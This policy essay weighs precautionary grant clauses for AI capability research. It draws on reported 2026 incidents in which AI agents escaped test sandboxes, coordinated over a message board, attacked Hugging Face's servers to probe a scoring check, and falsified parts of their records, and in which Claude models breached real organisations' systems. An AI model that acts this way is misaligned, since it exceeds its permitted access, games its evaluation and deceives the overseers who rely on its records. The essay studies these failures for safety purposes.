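*Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* argues that the dilemma is not a true one, which is often right for a single research project. The team loses control at a few identifiable steps, namely when it connects the system to a network, shares the model or publishes the method. A funder can therefore attach conditions to those steps without knowing what the hazard will be.

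*Social Control of Technological Risks* distinguishes how much people know about a technology from how well they can control it, and counts diffuse, poorly defined capabilities among the harder cases to manage. General-purpose AI fits that description. But AI is easier to control at the research stage, when prior review takes place.

### When planning for the worst case is reasonable

One way to decide under ignorance is to compare the worst outcome of each option and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. As a general rule this is absurd, since nobody who followed it would cross a road. In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, adapting an argument by John Rawls, proposed a "core precautionary principle" that limits the rule to cases that meet three conditions:

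- the decision-makers have no reliable probabilities;
- they care little about the gains they would give up by being cautious;
- the other options could lead to outcomes they cannot accept.

He added that the outcomes must be realistic, so that an applicant does not have to answer every frightening story.

AI proposals meet these conditions unevenly. Probabilities are unreliable for a new kind of agent, but less so for a model that forecasts hospital admissions, because hospitals can compare its forecasts with past records. An unacceptable outcome is easy to describe for the agent that finds security flaws, because the agent might disable a hospital's computers. For the persuasive chatbot, people disagree about how much influence on voters is intolerable, so the difficulty is partly ambiguity.

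The condition about gains is the hardest to meet if caution means refusing the project, because capability research can have large benefits. It is much easier to meet if caution means doing the work differently. Suppose that a funder can allow an agent project on an open network, allow it only on an isolated one, or refuse it, with these invented values:

| Choice | Value if there is a serious hazard | Value if there is none |
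|---|---|---|
| Open network | −100 | 10 |
| Isolated network | −5 | 9 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 |

A funder that looked only at the worst case would refuse, because 0 is better than −5. But refusal gives up a possible gain of 9, and Gardiner's argument supports refusal only if the funder cares little about that gain. Choosing the isolated network over the open one reduces the possible gain by only 1 and avoids most of the possible loss.

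If *p* is the chance of a serious hazard, the open network is worth 10 − 110*p* on average and the isolated one 9 − 14*p*. Isolation is the best choice for any *p* between about 1% and 64%. Two experts who estimate *p* at 2% and 50% can therefore agree on isolation, which is as near as a funder can get to deciding without a reliable probability.

Philosophers dispute Gardiner's conditions. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) distinguishes disliking unknown probabilities from giving bad outcomes extra weight even when the probabilities are known, and argues that the second is the better foundation for the precautionary principle. On that view, a funder with good accident statistics could still demand isolation. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) doubts that there is a single precautionary principle, and argues that a handful of practices from navigation better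 match people's intuitions about precaution. Practices are also easier than a principle to write into a grant agreement.

### The incidents of 2026

Two sets of incidents in 2026 show how such practices might perform. In July, during tests of whether OpenAI's models could find and exploit software flaws, AI agents escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the agents were meant to work separately and without internet access. They left messages for one another on a shared internal service, reached the internet through flaws in that service, and ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. They also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research systems.

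Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a week, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the test was scored. They had worked out the answers early on but expected the scoring program to check how they got them. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack did not improve their scores.

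On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The company found that this had happened in six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed. Claude had been told in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left a connection open. Most of the time, Claude treated the real systems as part of the exercise.

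Most of this evidence comes from the companies themselves. Wijk and colleagues, who work for METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI but did not investigate the earlier incidents in training or OpenAI's response. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They also had to leave much of the analysis to AI tools that they describe as often unreliable.

Both companies were running these tests to learn how dangerous their models were. A funder that reviewed only capability research might have exempted the tests as safety work.

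### Isolation, scale and access

Isolation by default means a system that can take actions has no outside connection unless the team justifies one. Both companies intended to follow this rule, and their isolation failed for different reasons. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, but the agents combined flaws nobody knew about. Anthropic's test machines had a working outside connection, which a check from inside the machine could have revealed before the first run.

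A pilot would probably not have revealed the hazard. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so a pilot of 300 typical runs would have had about a 1.3% chance of including at least one. The real figure depends on which tests the pilot used, because four of the six runs came from the same test. Checking the connection in each setup takes far fewer resources than running agents until one finds it.

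The first section's clause for the agent that finds security flaws would have done this, because it withholds money for training until the team submits the results of an isolation test. That test would have caught Anthropic's open connection if the team had run it on every setup, but OpenAI's sandbox might have passed. OpenAI now wants its controls built so that no single compromised service can give access to the internet.

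In the invented calculation, if isolation fails in one hazardous project out of five and the full loss of 100 follows, isolation remains the best choice only while the chance of a hazard is between about 1% and 27%. A funder that fears the chance is higher should refuse the project or find a second barrier. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

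Limits on scale and access reduce the damage after isolation fails. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that used the same internal service, and Wijk and colleagues found that the agents together achieved things none could have achieved alone. If 1,200 agents can all communicate, they form 719,400 possible pairs. Dividing them into groups of ten, each with its own copy of the service, reduces that to 5,400. The number of pairs is only a crude measure of danger, but separate copies would have made it harder for one agent's discovery to reach hundreds of others.

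This would not have required fewer runs, and researchers need many to observe rare behaviour. Access limits also apply to stored passwords and keys. The agents that entered OpenAI's own systems could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Safeguards also involve a trade-off. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software surrounding its public ChatGPT product could reduce its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in this test by a factor of more than 100. Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour it found. But both companies had switched such protections off to measure what the models could do without them. A funder that required the safeguards would make the test safer but defeat its purpose, so it has to rely more on isolation for this kind of work.

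### Stopping when something unexpected happens

A stopping condition based on surprise does not name a harm. It lists what the approved plan says will not happen, such as a message between agents that are supposed to work separately, and obliges the team to halt the affected runs if it does. The accounts by OpenAI and Axios mention several events that would have met such a condition before the attack began on 11 July:

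| Date | Event | Time before the attack | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet | About six weeks | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert about suspicious activity | Two weeks | On-call staff decide that the test need not stop |
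| 4 July | Heavy agent activity makes the shared service fail | One week | Security staff rebuild the service, and testing resumes |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board | Three days | The monitors that read agents' reasoning are not running on these tests |

OpenAI concedes that some early signals should have led to an earlier response. The staff on call in June could have stopped the test, and they used their judgement. A fixed stopping condition would have taken the decision out of their hands. That is its main advantage but also its main drawback, because researchers see odd results every week and most are harmless. If a day's pause costs £5,000 and a breach would cost £1 million, stopping is worthwhile only if at least one surprise in 200 would otherwise lead to a breach. A team can make stopping more worthwhile by listing a few serious surprises and pausing only the runs they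 affect.

The models also explained away surprises. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned at one point that its planned step would be a real attack if the internet connection was real, but then concluded that it was still in a simulation. An older model, Opus 4.7, recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real but carried on. Only the newest, an internal research model, stopped once it had evidence that its target was real. Anthropic cautions that three incidents are not a controlled comparison, so a funder should not accept "the model will stop itself" as a mitigation.

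Someone also has to notice when agents do something unexpected. OpenAI says that its current monitors, had they been running, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had improved its monitoring using what it learned from the same incident, so the result may overstate how well the monitors work. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the records they evaluated, though only on a small scale. A monitor that relies on these records needs a second source, such as network traffic logged somewhere the agents can't reach.

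### Reporting incidents and returning to the reviewers

Incident reporting requires a team to tell someone outside the project about accidents and near misses, whether or not they fit a category on a form. Anthropic's disclosure is good evidence that such reporting can work. The company began its review because OpenAI had published its own incident on 21 July. Anthropic started reading records on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day, and had identified all three incidents by 24 July. The earliest dated from April, and before the review neither Anthropic nor the two affected organisations it had managed to reach had noticed anything.

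Reports inside a company matter just as much. At OpenAI, one team had seen the agents' messages in May, but that didn't help the people handling the July outage understand what the message board meant. A grant agreement could name one person to receive every such report across a funder's projects, because an event that looks trivial in one project may be the third of its kind.

METR wants companies to log these incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR has documented dozens more cases across the major AI companies. Voluntary arrangements put pressure on investigators. Wijk and colleagues write that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, and that this affected some judgement calls,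 though they stand by their conclusions. A funder would not depend on an invitation if it made reporting a condition of the grant.

A duty to return to the reviewers goes further, because it requires new approval when an assumption behind the original approval turns out to be false. OpenAI's July tests would have required new approval under this rule. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet. Events before the outage had shown that they were not, but testing resumed after the repair. OpenAI has since clarified who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. Horizon Europe requires grant holders to report substantial new ethics issues, but a committee that meets monthly would have been too slow for this case, because the agents were communicating again by the day OpenAI finished rebuilding the service. The reviewers would need someone on call, and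 the runs would have to stay paused until that person replied.

### Exercises that assume the project has failed

Some hazards are unknown only because nobody has tried to think of them. A team can look for them in a premortem, an exercise of about an hour that the psychologist Gary Klein popularised. The team imagines that its project has already failed badly, and each member writes down why. This makes it easier for junior members to raise doubts, since criticising the plan is the task.

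Imagination has limits, however. One of the three outside investigators, who studies AI risk for a living, called her personal account *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. A more mechanical version is to list everything the plan takes for granted and assume that each item is false. For OpenAI's test, the list might have read:

- The agents cannot reach the internet.
- The agents cannot communicate with one another.
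- The tasks are possible.
- The records show what the agents did.

In July none of these was reliably true. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Some of them were impossible, so an agent that kept trying could do little except cheat. A team that had asked what its agents would do with an impossible task might have given them a way to stop. OpenAI is now training its models to stop in such cases.

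Such a list is easy to write afterwards, and nobody knows how many other assumptions OpenAI's staff would have listed beforehand alongside these four. A funder could test whether the exercise helps teams anticipate incidents by assigning it to a random half of its funded teams and comparing how many of each half's later incidents appeared in their plans.

### What a form would have missed

The hazard was known in the sense that a competent applicant would have entered "an agent reaches outside systems" on a risk register for either company's tests. The applicant would probably have rated the likelihood "low" and listed the mitigation as "the agents run in a sandbox", and a reviewer would have had no reason to object.

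The form would have missed the reasons the mitigation failed. Because the agents were planned to be separate, OpenAI's applicants would have assessed them one at a time, and the register would have had no row for hundreds of agents sharing discoveries and adopting one another's goals. The applicants would also have found it hard to predict that agents would attack another company to study a scoring check that did not exist.

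The statement that misled everyone in Anthropic's tests would have been true of the plan. The company writes that a test containing only fictional scenarios may seem low-risk because nothing inside it is real. One of its fictional companies happened to share a name with a real website. That coincidence is trivial if the machine is offline, so a researcher asked on a form about harm to outsiders would honestly have answered "none".

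Stirling's scheme may explain why the requirements differ so much in value here. The outcome was known but its probability was not, and the route to it fell under what Stirling calls ignorance. The form could have recorded the outcome. Testing the connection, separating the agents and stopping at the first forbidden message would each have helped without anyone predicting the route.

### The opposite error

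Such requirements can also guard against harms that turn out to be small or absent. One common worst case is that AI will enable untrained people to do dangerous laboratory biology. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues reported a randomised trial with 153 novices and AI models from mid-2025. On the main measure, 5.2% of the novices with AI succeeded, compared with 6.6% of those without it, and the difference was not significant.

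Suppose a funder had refused every project combining AI and biology because of what novices might do. On this evidence, it would have given up research and prevented little harm. If its rule had also stopped the trial, it would have been less likely to learn of its mistake.

The trial was too small to rule out that AI doubled the novices' chance of success. The percentages fit four successes among 77 people and five among 76, which gives a rough 95% confidence interval for the effect of AI from about 10 percentage points worse to 7 points better. The trial would have needed about 630 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling. It also does not show what newer models can do, or how much AI helps people who are already trained.

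Gardiner's conditions still help sort the possible responses. The trial makes a large effect on novices less likely, but the probability remains unreliable and the worst outcome would still be unacceptable. The precautions a funder can reasonably demand therefore depend on what would be lost by adopting them. Most biologists would lose little if access to a model trained on dangerous viruses were restricted, but refusing to fund AI tools for biology would sacrifice a great deal. After this trial, a funder would need other evidence, about trained users or newer models, to justify that refusal.

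## Arguments for and against precautionary clauses in AI capability research

Supporters of precautionary clauses emphasize the harm a clause might prevent, while opponents emphasize the cures, products and safety findings it might delay or block. No funder is known to have compared similar capability projects with and without a clause, so both sides rely largely on experience with other technologies and with small schemes such as Stanford's.

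### Harms that nobody can undo

A model's weights are the numbers that store what it learned in training. Once a team posts them online, anyone can copy them, run the model privately and train away its safeguards. If somebody later discovers that the model helps people design viruses, the team can delete its own copy but not the others. A team that withholds the weights can still release them later. Supporters of precaution therefore argue that a funder that can't tell whether a release would be safe should prefer withholding the weights, because that decision can be reversed.

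In *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), published by the American think tank ITIF, Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin argue against the precautionary principle. They prefer an "innovation principle", under which governments generally encourage new technology because most of it poses "modest and not irreversible risks". But they concede that precaution makes sense for nuclear power, where a mistake can be catastrophic. The disagreement is therefore over which AI projects resemble nuclear power. A model trained on dangerous viruses plausibly does, unlike one that translates novels.

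A better reply is that delay can also cause irreversible harm. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Amodei runs Anthropic and wants AI development to slow down, so he is not using the story to argue against precaution, but it supports that argument. If a clause had delayed the cure by another year, the patients who died during that year would have lost as much as the victims of a reckless release.

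A funder therefore can't treat refusal as harmless just because it could change its mind later. The reply is strongest against clauses that delay a whole project. If a clause delays only the release of weights, the scientists can keep using the model, and the delay mainly hurts outsiders who want to check it or build on it.

### Who should produce the evidence

The people proposing a project usually know the most about it and can run tests that reviewers can't. If the funder has to prove danger, the proposers gain nothing by testing and may prefer not to know the risks. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, citing work by Arcuri, gives this as the main practical argument for putting the burden of proof on the proposer, who then has a reason to gather information. Anthropic's experience in 2026 fits the argument. Its models had been breaking into real organisations since April without the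 company noticing. Once OpenAI's disclosure gave Anthropic a reason to look, it identified all three incidents within two days.

Opponents answer that nobody can prove a new agent harmless, so a duty to prove it amounts to a ban. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this misreads the requirement, because the proposer only has to show safety up to some threshold. The threshold still determines who can afford to apply. As a rule of thumb, a team needs about 300 runs without an accident to claim that accidents happen in fewer than 1% of runs, and about 3,000 to claim fewer than 0.1%. A doctoral student probably can't pay for that many runs, though a large laboratory can.

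The two sides can also share the burden. Whoever wants a restriction first offers some evidence that the activity could do serious or irreversible harm, and the proposer then supplies information about it. The clause drafted earlier for the agent that finds security flaws works this way, since the applicants have to test their network's isolation only if there are specific reasons to worry.

The applicants who know a method best may not be the best judges of its consequences. In 26 of 35 projects, Stanford's panel raised a risk that the applicants had missed. Applicants who choose their own tests can choose easy ones. They can sensibly provide access and run the tests, but someone else should have a say in which tests they run.

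### Compulsion, timing and ritual

EPSRC promoted responsible innovation for years, but university researchers took it up only to a limited extent. At Stanford, 37% of the researchers whose projects passed without a further round would repeat the review only if a funder required it. A voluntary scheme would lose them, and probably also the teams that most need a second opinion. A mandatory scheme also protects careful teams, because a team that spends a month on safety tests has fewer results to show than a rival for the same renewal that skips them.

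Supporters add that a design is easiest to change before anyone has built it. Before the first run, a team whose agents rewrite training code can remove the agents' write access to a shared disk in minutes. If the team makes that change after 1,000 runs, it may have to repeat all of them, because the earlier agents worked under different conditions from the later ones.

However, as Collingridge saw, people also know least at the start, so an early change may address the wrong problem. This risk is smaller for isolation, backups and limited access, which help against many hazards and are easy to arrange early. Conditions on publication are more likely to be misjudged if set early, so a funder can reserve the right to impose them and decide after seeing some results.

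When funders require researchers to reflect on risk, researchers learn to write whatever gets them through. The requirement takes up honest researchers' time without stopping careless ones, who learn the approved phrases. In 2009, EPSRC's carbon-capture applicants mostly listed minor laboratory hazards on a compulsory form. A language model can now write a respectable risk statement in seconds, so good prose is even weaker evidence of thought than it was then.

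A funder can respond by asking for things that text alone can't supply, such as the result of an isolation test, and by checking whether projects follow their conditions. Amodei wants AI companies to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, so that they can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows its stated practices (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). A research council couldn't place evaluators in every laboratory, but it could visit a few at random. If 40 of its 200 projects ignored their conditions, 20 random visits would find about four of them, and would miss them all only about 1% of the time.

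### Whether strong precaution forbids everything

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known philosophical objection to the strong precautionary principle. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) argues that the principle leads to no decisions, rather than to bad ones, because it forbids every option, including doing nothing.

A rule that forbids any step that might cause serious harm until someone has shown the step to be safe can forbid both a step and its alternative. Long trials protect patients from bad drugs but also keep good drugs from people who need them, so the rule forbids both long trials and short ones. Banning nuclear power may increase the use of coal, which warms the climate, so the rule forbids both nuclear power and the ban. Sunstein distinguishes the benefits a regulation eliminates, such as access to good drugs, from the new dangers it creates, such as warming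 from coal.

The strong rule leads to the same impasse with the agent that finds security flaws. It forbids the funder to pay for the agent, because the agent might attack a hospital, and it forbids the funder to refuse, because criminals might attack the hospital through a flaw that the agent would have found first.

Sunstein argues that people believe the precautionary principle guides them because they look at only part of the problem. They mind losses more than missed gains, trust nature more than new technology, and worry about dangers that come easily to mind. They also neglect how unlikely a danger is and a regulation's other effects. A panel that met in August 2026, just after the attack on Hugging Face, would have found it easier to picture an escaped agent than a software flaw that went unfixed because a project never happened.

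His objection does not apply to weak versions of the principle, which he calls truisms, though useful ones, because some people do demand certainty before they will act. He also finds the European Commission's 2000 communication generally sensible, and suggests matching the response to the strength of the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify more research, stronger evidence telling the public, and still stronger evidence controls. A funder could write such a scale into a grant agreement.

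In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Daniel Steel tries to defend a version of the principle that is more than a truism. He describes a dilemma in which weak versions seem trivial and strong ones seem incoherent, and he rejects several simple solutions. Ignoring dangers below a minimum standard of evidence doesn't help, because the side effects of a precaution may meet the same standard. Saying that a precaution is always against one particular danger doesn't help either, because a doctor who prescribes antibiotics to prevent an infection after surgery still has to consider whether bacteria will become resistant.

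Steel's own answer is proportionality, which he defines by two requirements. *Consistency* means that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution must not also count against that precaution. *Efficiency* means choosing the least costly of the precautions that pass this test. Both requirements are subordinate to a rule that uncertainty must not become a reason for inaction against a serious threat. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises the procedure as setting a safety target, counting any failure to meet it as the harm, and then looking for the least demanding standard of evidence that gives consistent advice.

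For the security-flaw agent, suppose that the harm is a serious attack on an outside computer. Three standards of evidence give different results:

| Evidence needed that an option leads to the harm | Open network | Refusal | Isolated network | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The harm is conceivable | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out | No option left, as Sunstein says |
| There are specific grounds, such as a pilot test | Ruled out if the pilot showed attacks | Possibly ruled out | Allowed | Isolation |
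| Someone has proved it | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | No protection until after an attack |

Under the middle standard, isolation is consistent, since nobody has specific grounds to think that disconnecting a test network will cause an attack. It is less clear whether refusal is consistent. The UK AI Security Institute's May 2026 post *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* notes that defenders have reported significant advances in using recent models to find flaws. That may or may not be specific enough to count against refusing one project. If refusal is also consistent, efficiency still favours isolation as long as it is less burdensome than giving up the project.

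This is a good answer to Sunstein for projects with a middle option that sacrifices little. It helps less when every option carries serious dangers. Amodei writes that declining to build AI may leave it to authoritarian powers. Someone who takes that danger as seriously as an escaped agent would have to raise the standard of evidence until only one of the two dangers met it, and might end up with a clause that almost never applies. Steel accepts this kind of consequence. He holds that the principle can't justify an action that no version of it can consistently recommend, and gives the example of a pre-emptive war such as the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

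The scheme also doesn't settle what counts as a serious harm. It won't satisfy people who think expected costs and benefits should decide everything. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* groups Steel with writers whose version of the principle can require cautious choices that a standard cost-benefit analysis would reject.

### The cost of slowing useful work

Castro and McLaughlin argue that precaution makes AI slower to develop, more expensive and less widely used. They sort the policies they oppose into bans, requirements for prior permission, and restrictions they consider unnecessary. A precautionary clause for research is usually a requirement for prior permission. They would rather governments wait and write narrow rules for specific problems if any arise.

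ITIF contrasts New York's rules for testing self-driving cars with California's, which it presents as the sensible alternative. New York required companies to test under state police supervision and to pay for the escort, and very little testing took place there. California required a person behind the wheel in 2014 and allowed cars without one in 2018, after the technology had improved. California's approach was also precautionary, since the state imposed a cheap safeguard first and relaxed it as evidence came in, much as a funder does with stage gates. The comparison is therefore an argument against expensive precautions and hardly one against precaution in general.

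Some conditions could also lower the quality of AI systems or keep out small firms. Researchers at a New York hospital built Deep Patient, a system that learned from the records of 700,000 patients and predicted schizophrenia and other diseases very well. Its developers could not easily explain its predictions, so a rule requiring explanations from every medical AI might have excluded it. DeepMind built an eye-scan system that shows doctors the signs of disease it has found, but ITIF notes that this took one of the world's leading AI companies nearly two years. According to ITIF, Europe's data-protection law also caused a 30% fall in the market share of small online advertising firms that could not easily comply.

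Most of this evidence concerns products such as facial recognition, delivery robots and driverless trucks, which were ready for use or close to it when the rules applied. A grant clause affects fewer people and applies earlier, so it could do much less harm, or more if it stops the one project that would have led to a cure. Waiting for specific problems also works only if the first occurrence is tolerable. The Hugging Face break-in was probably an acceptable way to learn, but an engineered epidemic would not be.

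Castro and McLaughlin warn that systems which change often could need repeated approval, a concern that applies fully to capability research. Suppose a team updates its agent every week for three years and each version needs a two-week review. The reviews would take 312 weeks, twice as long as the project. A workable clause has to let reviewers approve a range of changes in advance, so that only changes outside that range need another review. China's measures similarly let two committee members review small changes to an approved plan.

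A funder can also account for lost benefits by using *minimax regret* as its decision rule. For each option and each possible state of the world, the funder subtracts the option's result from the best result available in that state. It then picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. Choosing the option with the least bad worst case, by contrast, ignores lost benefits. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Chisholm and Clarke prefer minimax regret as a reading of the precautionary principle because it gives some weight to lost benefits. Hansson rejects it because he thinks taking precautions means avoiding the worst case.

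The two rules disagree about the invented agent project that a funder could allow on an open network, allow on an isolated one, or refuse. With a serious hazard, these options were worth −100, −5 and 0. Without one, they were worth 10, 9 and 0. The regrets are:

| Choice | Regret if there is a serious hazard | Regret if there is none | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open network | 100 | 0 | 100 |
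| Isolated network | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Refusal | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The funder refuses if it considers only the worst case, but chooses isolation if it minimises regret, as long as the possible loss on the isolated network is no more than 10. Minimising regret handles the innovation objection more fairly, but it requires numerical values for the outcomes, while the worst-case rule requires only a ranking.

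### What review costs researchers

The evidence on ethics review is mostly about time, and the Ada Lovelace Institute found that committee members had too little. Stanford's scheme seems to take applicants little time. If each statement took two hours, the 272 teams in its 2026 seed round would have spent about 19 hours for each of the 29 grants. At $100 an hour, that is roughly 2.5% of a $75,000 grant, not counting the panel's time.

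The hours researchers spend complying with precautionary clauses are easy to count. The greater harm would be good studies that researchers changed for the worse, delayed or never proposed, and these leave no results to examine. Drug approval has the same bias, because a patient harmed by a drug can blame the regulator that allowed it, while a patient who dies before a drug reaches the market may never know it existed. Supporters of clauses therefore can't treat an absence of complaints as evidence that a clause does little harm to research.

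A clause triggered by dangerous capabilities is meant to make research safer, but it could slow safety research the most. To test whether a model can break out of a sandbox, researchers have to let it try, often with its safeguards switched off. Their proposal has to describe the danger plainly because the danger is the subject of the study, so it will always trigger the clause, while a proposal that promises only "better planning" will not.

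The attack on Hugging Face and Anthropic's three break-ins all came from tests of how dangerous models were, so exempting safety research from review would exempt the kind of work that led to them. An exemption would also give every team a reason to call its work safety research. A funder could instead inspect a laboratory's isolation once, then approve individual tests there within days as long as nobody changes the setup. This would check the isolation, which failed in 2026, without holding up each experiment. Fast approval matters because the models under study soon change.

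### Four-month doublings and yearly reviews

Researchers track AI progress partly by the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take human experts. A model with an 80% time horizon of one hour succeeds at hour-long tasks 80% of the time. AISI fitted a curve to METR's figures for software tasks and found that the 80% time horizon had doubled about every four months since late 2024, or every 4.2 months excluding the recent model Claude Mythos Preview.

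A horizon that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* months. If *d* is 4, it grows eightfold between annual reviews and nearly threefold between six-monthly ones. The table also includes two of AISI's own estimates of the doubling time for computer-security tasks: 8 months, from November 2025, and 4.7 months, from February 2026.

| Time that passes | Doubling every 4 months | Every 4.7 months | Every 8 months |
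|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks, as in Stanford's review | 1.08 times | 1.07 | 1.04 |
| 60 days, as in two successive Chinese reviews | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Six months | 2.8 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| One year | 8 | 5.9 | 2.8 |
| Three years, a common length for a grant | 512 | 202 | 23 |

The estimated rate also changes. A funder that set its review dates in November 2025 using the eight-month estimate would have found three months later that AISI had nearly halved that estimate. Two newer models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded the February trend, and AISI could not tell whether they marked a new trend.

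These results do not show that models become eight times as dangerous in a year, because longer tasks are not always more harmful and a model that completes a task in a test may fail against a defended network. The measurements are also weak for the longest tasks, which matter most. Only six of AISI's tasks take experts eight hours or more, and the newest models complete almost all of them even with a limit on how much text they can process. AISI writes that its curve is not a prediction, so the three-year row shows only what would happen if the trend continued.

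Even so, the numbers weaken the case for prior review that asks applicants to predict what their agents will be able to do in the third year. Such predictions are close to worthless if the applicants are relying on a model that does not yet exist. But most of a good clause does not depend on them. The network needs to be isolated whether the agents can work alone for ten minutes or ten hours, though isolation is more urgent at ten hours. A two-week review is also fast enough, since capabilities grow by only about 8% in that time.

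What the pace does undermine is an approval that lasts until a fixed date. A clause could instead send the project back when a capability changes. For the code-rewriting agents, it might read:

> The team must pause and return to the reviewers before it replaces the underlying model, or when its agents first succeed in at least 80% of attempts at tasks that take a human expert four hours.

If the agents start at 30 minutes, they would need three doublings to reach that point. This would take one year at the four-month rate and two years at the eight-month rate, and they might never reach it if progress stalled. The reviewers would meet when there was something new to consider.

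Waiting for the release of a new model would not be enough, because a model can become more capable while keeping the same name. AISI received a later version of Mythos Preview that completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack no model had completed before, in three of ten attempts. The team therefore has to keep testing, and somebody has to pay for the tests and replace them when they become too easy. A yearly review is still useful in case the tests miss something.

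Reviewers also need a safety margin, because nobody tests every day. Toxicologists deal with a similar problem by usually dividing a dose that seems acceptable in animals by 100 before applying it to people. If reviewers set the threshold below the capability that worries them by a factor of *M*, and capability doubles every *d* months, the margin lasts *d* × log₂ *M* months. With four-month doublings, a factor of two gives them four months to respond, and the toxicologists' factor of 100 gives them only about 27.

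Governments move more slowly than AI development. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years AI models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Congress gave NSF two years to change its instructions to applicants, enough time for a 64-fold increase at the current rate. Lawmakers would do better to specify in law who must test, who reviews the results and who can stop the work, and leave the thresholds to officials who can revise them in weeks.

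### Clauses that bind only universities

Companies pay for most frontier training themselves, so grant panels never review it. Opponents can fairly say that a clause would restrict academics who train small models and leave the largest projects untouched. Some academics might also move to companies, where they would publish less of their work.

Whether such moves would defeat the clause's purpose depends on how many people leave. Suppose a hazardous project has a 10% chance of a serious accident without a clause, 2% with one, and 15% if it moves to a less careful company. If a share *s* of projects moves, the average risk is 2 + 13*s* per cent, so the clause still reduces accidents unless more than about 62% of the projects move. If the companies are no more dangerous than an unregulated university, the clause never increases accidents, whatever share moves. No one seems to have measured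 how many researchers leave because of review, and those reluctant to repeat Stanford's process would not necessarily leave.

The argument that precautionary clauses don't reach companies is stronger against clauses meant to slow AI down than against those meant to prevent accidents. A university achieves little by declining to make models more capable if a company does the same work a month later, but isolating its AI agents protects its neighbours whatever companies do.

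Academic research can still matter to the frontier, because a good method spreads even if it was first used on a small model. If the code-rewriting agents worked, companies could apply the method to training runs thousands of times larger than the university's. A clause on publication could therefore have some effect outside the university, though companies might find the method themselves within a few months.

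American officials have restricted AI companies by means other than prior review. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers after officials found that it had similar capabilities. Those measures limited access to finished models, but a company could still train its next model, which is the stage prior review is meant to cover.

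### Calls to slow down in 2026

In 2026 many employees of the leading AI companies asked for a measure that would bind all the companies. Their statement, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared on 28 July. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* counted 1,134 signatures from these employees. Willison later gave the number as 1,324 and listed Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Ilya Sutskever, formerly of OpenAI, among the signatories.

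The signatories wrote that the world lacks the tools to "deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. They did not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. They were particularly concerned with AI that automates AI research, which the hypothetical code-rewriting team is working on. Because the request is modest, a signature is weak evidence of which limits the signer would accept.

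They asked for international action because no company wants to slow down alone, a problem that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares to the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each of two companies values a joint slowdown at 3 and a race at 1. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing is worth 1 more to each company whatever its rival does, so both race and get 1 instead of 3. A penalty greater than 1 for racing would make slowing down the better choice for both, but a grant clause can't impose that penalty on both companies.

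Amodei went further in September, writing, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." The growing use of AI to build its successors and the attack by OpenAI's agents had persuaded him. According to The Indian Express, he warned that within six to 12 months, more capable agents acting against their developers' intentions could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The newspaper also reports that he proposed three steps: AI companies would admit outside evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian states. He does not want a slowdown that lets China overtake the United States.

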